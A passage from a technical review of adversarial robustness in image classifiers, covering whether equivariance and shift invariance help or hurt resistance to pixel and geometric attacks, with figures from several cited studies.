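No independent team appears to have published an adaptive attack on the equivariance defence. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected reproducible defences from 46 papers, which they describe as the largest such collection. It includes the contrastive method but not the equivariance one. They had found 211 suitable papers with public code but could not get most of the code to run within a few hours, so many defences may never be tested again.

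Some later defences have been tested as the audit advised. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) attacks each image in several ways and counts the defence as beaten if any attack succeeds. Some of these attacks exploit the method's reliance on the network's first prediction of the label.

*Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) pursues an idea from the end of Croce and colleagues' audit, that a slow defence might be worthwhile if it slows the attacker even more. As with random transformations, though, the defender has to spend the extra time on every image, while the attacker spends it only on the attacked ones.

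*ATAC* (2025) is closer to the equivariance method. It protects CLIP by measuring how an image's internal features drift under augmentation and correcting them when the drifts point in similar directions. The paper tests this defence against attackers who know every component, including the threshold that triggers the correction. One attack triggers the correction while searching for a perturbation that makes the whole procedure fail. The same approach might work against the equivariance defence, by choosing a perturbation from which the search for agreement leads to a wrong label.

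Weaker tests remain common. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) prepares its attacks on plain CLIP and assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the defence. It calls this realistic because CLIP is public and a deployer's defence may not be. The equivariance defence did well under the same assumption, but its score on ordinary Cityscapes images fell by almost two thirds once the attacker took the defence into account.

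Testing the equivariance defence properly needs little new research, because its code is public and the attacks exist. AI agents may soon make such tests routine. When Carlini and colleagues asked agents to break defences, the best agent broke 21% of those with real research code. The agents used models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far behind those available in late 2026.

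## Whether symmetry protects against small pixel changes

Mao and colleagues' repair is meant to restore a symmetry that an attack has damaged. An exact symmetry might instead make a model harder to attack in the first place. It stops attacks that use only transformations from its group, but pixel perturbations almost never belong to the group. Most experiments on this question use networks with built-in or trained symmetry, and their results conflict.

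Invariance alone does not determine how well a classifier resists small pixel changes. Suppose a classifier is exactly invariant to quarter-turns, and a perturbation δ fools it on a photograph x. Applying a quarter-turn g to x + δ gives gx + gδ, which must get the same wrong label, and gδ is exactly as large as δ. The classifier is therefore as easy to fool on every turned copy as on the original, as Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can we have it all?*

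### Attacks by rotation and attacks on pixels

Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, compared ordinary networks with equivariant ones. On CIFAR-10, they used a 44-layer network and a version equivariant to quarter-turns and reflections, each with 2.6 million parameters. Attacks that rotated images by up to 10 degrees and shifted them by up to 3 pixels succeeded 88.4% of the time against the ordinary network and 70.1% against the equivariant one.

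The benefit extended somewhat beyond the exact symmetry, since rotations of 10 degrees are outside the group of quarter-turns, but it wasn't consistent. On handwritten digits, the same kind of attack succeeded 6.2% of the time on an ordinary network and 20.5% of the time on a network designed for rotations by any angle. On ImageNet, an equivariant network lowered the attack's success rate only from 6.8% to 5.7%.

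Dumont and colleagues found that extra symmetry gave no significant protection against pixel perturbations. They used two standard attacks, including the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. The attacks completely fooled nearly all the networks, with or without the extra symmetry. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* likewise credits rotation-equivariant networks only with resistance to geometric attacks.

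### A claim of robustness without adversarial training

*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* reports a large benefit against the same kind of pixel attack. Its most symmetric network has ten convolutional layers equivariant to quarter-turns and trains only on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.03 per colour value, it kept 67.1% accuracy under FGSM and 52.4% under projected gradient descent (PGD), the multi-step version. An ordinary network with adversarial training kept 66.1% and 54.0%. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the 0.03 limit is close to the usual 8/255, at which networks without adversarial training normally keep almost no accuracy.

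The paper also tests networks whose first layer combines an ordinary branch with parallel branches equivariant to rotation or scaling, while all later layers are ordinary. On CIFAR-100, with pixel changes limited to 0.01, accuracy under PGD was 2.5% for an ordinary network, 24.7% with a rotation branch, 21.3% with a scaling branch and 29.6% with both. These gains are hard to attribute to exact symmetry, since the ordinary branch and later layers don't preserve it.

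The paper's theory doesn't explain the gains either. One theorem proves that the gradient of the gap between the classifier's top two scores has the same length at every turned copy of an image. This makes the gap equally steep at all the copies, but doesn't limit how steep it is. A second theorem separates perturbations along the orbit (the set of turned copies) from those at right angles to it. Symmetry doesn't constrain the perturbations at right angles, as stated in the proof. For quarter-turns, the orbit is a few separate images, so no small perturbation moves along it.

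The attacks were probably too weak to show whether symmetry protects against small pixel changes. The paper uses only FGSM and PGD, which both rely on gradients, and doesn't give the number of PGD steps. Its results also vary in ways that symmetry doesn't explain. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, average accuracy under perturbations of up to 0.01 was 7.3% for the ordinary network and 13.6% with a rotation branch, but only 3.0% with both branches. The 52.4% is only an upper limit on the fully equivariant network's robustness until someone attacks it with AutoAttack and many more steps.

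### Networks that become easier to attack as they learn rotations

Kamath and colleagues found the opposite trend. They trained ordinary and rotation-equivariant networks on randomly rotated images. As they widened the range of angles from zero to 180 degrees in either direction, the predictions became more stable under rotation but less stable under PGD. Adversarial training had the reverse effect, and larger training perturbations made the predictions less stable under rotation. These trends held on several datasets, from handwritten digits to small ImageNet photographs.

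The supplement to *Can we have it all?* gives figures for a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with PGD perturbations limited to 8/255. The original column headings appear to be in the wrong order, so the labels here follow the only reading that fits the four attack settings tested.

| Rotations in training | Upright images | Rotated images | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
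|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 32.5 | 45.1 | 43.3 |
| Any angle | 54.3 | 53.9 | 33.1 | 32.8 |

Training on rotated images lowered robust accuracy by about 11 points, and using more attack steps hardly changed the drop. But it also lowered accuracy on upright images by 25 points. A network of the same size had to learn a harder task and learned it less well, and an image that it already misclassifies can't count as robust. Turning images upright for an already trained classifier needn't cause this loss, because the classifier never has to learn the other orientations.

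Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off, but only for an artificial distribution, as with the trade-off for random defences. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the label with probability p and stays in place when the input shifts. It also has many weak features, which move with the shift and which an attacker can reverse with small changes. If p is close to one half, accuracy on shifted inputs and accuracy under attack add up to at most about 100%.

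However, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is unaffected by the shifts or the attack, so its accuracy is p under both, or 95% when p = 0.95. The trade-off is therefore severe only when nearly all the useful information is in features that the attacker can reverse. The proof also doesn't show that invariance itself causes the loss, because it derives the result from an earlier trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy, and the same bound applies to inputs that haven't shifted at all.

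*Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement* (2020) trained classifiers on images designed to contain only features robust to pixel attacks. These classifiers resisted spatial attacks less well than those trained on natural images, even when their architectures were designed to handle such transformations. Robustness to pixel changes and robustness to rotation are evidently separate properties, and training for one can weaken the other. Kamath and colleagues achieved a better balance by perturbing randomly rotated images and gradually increasing both the rotations and the perturbations during training.

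### A bright dot and a dark dot

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example in which adding a symmetry makes a classifier much easier to fool. Each of the two classes is a single image of d pixels, with a dot in the same place on a grey background (0). The dot is bright (1) in one class and dark (−1) in the other.

A linear classifier can label the image "bright" if the pixel where the dot is has a positive value. An attacker has to lower this pixel from 1 to 0 to reach the boundary, so the image is at distance 1 from the boundary.

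Now average the classifier's score over all d shifts of the image, with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the opposite edge. Each pixel passes once through the position that the classifier reads, so the average is the mean brightness,

(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d)/d.

For the bright dot, this is 1/d. An attacker can reduce it to zero by subtracting 1/d from every pixel. The length of this perturbation is

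√(d × 1/d²) = 1/√d.

A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 pixels, so the distance from the boundary falls from 1 to 1/32. The attacker has to darken each pixel by only 1/1,024, about an eighth of one step on the usual 256-level scale.

Averaging causes this loss because only one of the 1,024 shifts puts the dot at the position the classifier reads. The other shifts give a score of zero, so averaging divides the classifier's score by 1,024. The steepness of the score falls only by a factor of 32, because an attacker can now use every pixel. Singla and colleagues prove that no linear classifier that separates two classes in all their shifted positions can do better than this, because the gap between the classes is at most √d times their difference in mean brightness. For the two dots this is 2/√d, or 1/√d on each side of the boundary.

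### An invariant rule that keeps most of the distance

A nonlinear rule can have the same symmetry without this weakness. It compares the input with bright dots and dark dots in all d positions and chooses the class of the nearest one. The squared distance from an input x to the bright dot at pixel j is

‖x‖² − 2x_j + 1,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. The nearest bright dot is therefore at the brightest pixel, and by the same argument the nearest dark dot is at the darkest pixel. The rule answers "bright" if the largest pixel value plus the smallest is positive. Shifting an image moves its values around without changing the largest or the smallest, so the rule is exactly invariant.

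The smallest change that fools the model lowers the bright dot from 1 to 0.5 and darkens one other pixel from 0 to −0.5. This change has length √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71, however many pixels the image has.

A bright dot at one pixel and a dark dot at another are √2 apart, so the point halfway between them is 0.71 from each. No shift-invariant rule can therefore keep both classes more than 0.71 from its decision boundary. Invariance reduces the distance from 1 to 0.71, and linear averaging reduces it further to 1/32.

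Adaptive canonicalization gives the same nearest-dot rule when applied to the one-pixel classifier. It takes each class's highest score over all shifts, which is the brightest pixel's value for "bright" and minus the darkest pixel's value for "dark". Two ways of imposing the same symmetry on the same classifier can therefore differ greatly in robustness. But nearest-neighbour matching still isn't a practical defence for photographs, because comparing raw pixels is a poor way to recognise objects.

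Averaging isn't always harmful either. Suppose a classifier gives the right class the highest score on all four turned copies of a photograph, and no perturbation of length up to r changes this on any copy. The right class then has the highest average score under the same perturbations, so the averaged classifier is at least as hard to fool as the original is on its weakest copy. In the dot example, the original classifier has no lead on 1,023 of the copies, so this guarantees nothing. For photographs, the weakest copies are likely to be the ones that aren't upright.

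### Does the dot example apply to real networks?

Singla and colleagues trained networks on the two dot images. The perturbations needed to fool a fully connected network, which has no built-in shift symmetry, had an average length close to 1, compared with roughly 1/√d for a shift-invariant convolutional network. They also proved that an infinitely wide convolutional network tells the two images apart by mean brightness alone. Both convolutional networks average their features over all positions before classifying, so these results can't separate the effect of invariance from that of averaging.

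In their most controlled test on real data, the networks differed only in the amount of padding around handwritten digits. A random shift left the prediction unchanged for 18% of images without padding and 98% with the most padding. The more shift-invariant networks were less robust to PGD attacks, but more padding again meant averaging over more positions, so shift invariance may not be the cause.

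The comparison of larger networks is weaker evidence because they differ in many ways besides shift invariance. AlexNet, an early image classifier, was less shift-invariant and more robust than newer convolutional networks, and vision transformers showed a similar pattern. The PGD attacks on the smaller networks used only ten steps, so the measured robustness of those networks may be too high.

An experiment with artificial data shows that shift invariance can also help. In the first dataset, both classes consist of random vectors. In the second, one class contains waves with odd frequencies and the other waves with even frequencies. The table shows the average length of the perturbation needed to fool each network, with 50 examples per class.

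| Data | Fully connected network | Shift-invariant network |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Waves | 0.129 | 0.272 |

Shifting a wave doesn't change its frequency, so the shifted copies of the two classes stay well apart. Shifting a random vector produces a new vector in an unrelated direction, so the gap between all the shifted copies and the other class is smaller. Singla and colleagues tentatively conclude that shift invariance reduces robustness when it narrows this gap, which agrees with the calculation for the dots.

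### Ignoring changes that matter

Robustness to small pixel changes is a kind of invariance, and a model can have too much of it. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) study attacks that change what an image shows without changing the model's output. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but the model still classifies it as a 3.

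The automatic attack took a digit and searched the training set for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then moved the original towards that image within the size limit. The manual attack consisted of editing 50 images by hand. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits, and an attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the automatic attack succeeded on 37% of images and the manual one on 88%.

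One of the tested models had a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% accuracy under any perturbation of this size. On the 100 automatically altered images, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time, consistent with the guarantee. But they matched the labels people gave the altered images only 63% of the time, and only 12% of the time on the images edited by hand. The proof is correct, but it assumes that no permitted perturbation changes the true label.

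This problem is worse for models that better resist ordinary attacks. On the images whose label the automatic attack had changed, an undefended model agreed with people 51% of the time, while a model designed to resist such perturbations agreed 8% of the time. Even models trained to resist changes below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones.

Choosing a better size limit doesn't fully solve the problem. A limit small enough to preserve every label leaves the model exposed to larger changes that people would consider harmless, while a larger limit forces it to ignore some changes that alter the correct label. A measure of distance that always matched human judgement would avoid this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task.

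The limit of 0.4 is about 13 times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so these results don't show that defences at the usual limit ignore important changes. Defences at larger limits may ignore them on CIFAR-10 too, since Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images.

True symmetries can reduce excessive invariance. Handwritten digits in the standard dataset are centred and tidy, so a model can rely on cues such as the number of bright pixels, which helps identify an 8 in this dataset but doesn't define one. When Tramèr and colleagues also trained models on slightly rotated and shifted digits, the models agreed with people more often on the altered images. Models trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended model. A false symmetry increases excessive invariance, as with the 6 and the 9 or Adly's wrong-group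 control.

### Removing positional encodings at inference

A strict symmetry can also make a network harder to train. Michaeli, Maron and Soudry (2026), in *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*, relax the symmetry during training and restore it before the network is used. They start with an image transformer designed to be invariant to shifts and add a positional encoding, which breaks the symmetry by marking where each image patch is. A coefficient λ scales this encoding and falls to zero during training, which leaves the original symmetric network.

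If p₀ is the encoding, the network has L layers, and each layer can magnify a difference in its input by at most a factor of M, the equivariance error is at most

2λM^L‖p₀‖.

This bound is zero when λ is zero. In practice the image transformer is only approximately invariant, because some of its operations aren't perfectly symmetric. The table shows its percentage accuracy on ImageNet, averaged over two training runs.

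| Network | Original images | Randomly shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 70.5 | 68.8 |
| Shift-invariant, no encoding | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| Shift-invariant, encoding kept | 71.4 | 70.3 |
| Shift-invariant, encoding removed | 71.1 | 71.1 |

Removing the encoding lowers accuracy by 0.3 points on the original images but gives the best accuracy on shifted ones. The difference is larger against an attacker who searches for the worst shift. If pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the other, as the network's symmetry assumes, the network that keeps its encoding loses substantially more accuracy than the one whose encoding was removed. The latter is about as robust as the network that never had an encoding.

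The advantage mostly disappears for more realistic shifts that crop the image or estimate colours between pixels. These shifts are close to the symmetry group but not in it. Michaeli and colleagues did not test perturbations of individual pixels, so their results support symmetry only as a defence against transformations in the group.

The same pattern held for 3D point clouds when an attacker tried many random rotations and kept the most damaging one. Removing the encoding made the network more robust, although keeping it could slightly improve accuracy in ordinary tests.

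Removing a positional encoding works only if training has prepared the network for it. In one point-cloud network, removing an encoding whose strength was fixed during training lowered accuracy from 88.8% to 74.1%. When the network could learn the encoding's strength, accuracy was 88.6% with or without it. Someone who has only a trained network therefore can't expect to delete its positional encodings and gain a symmetry without losing accuracy.
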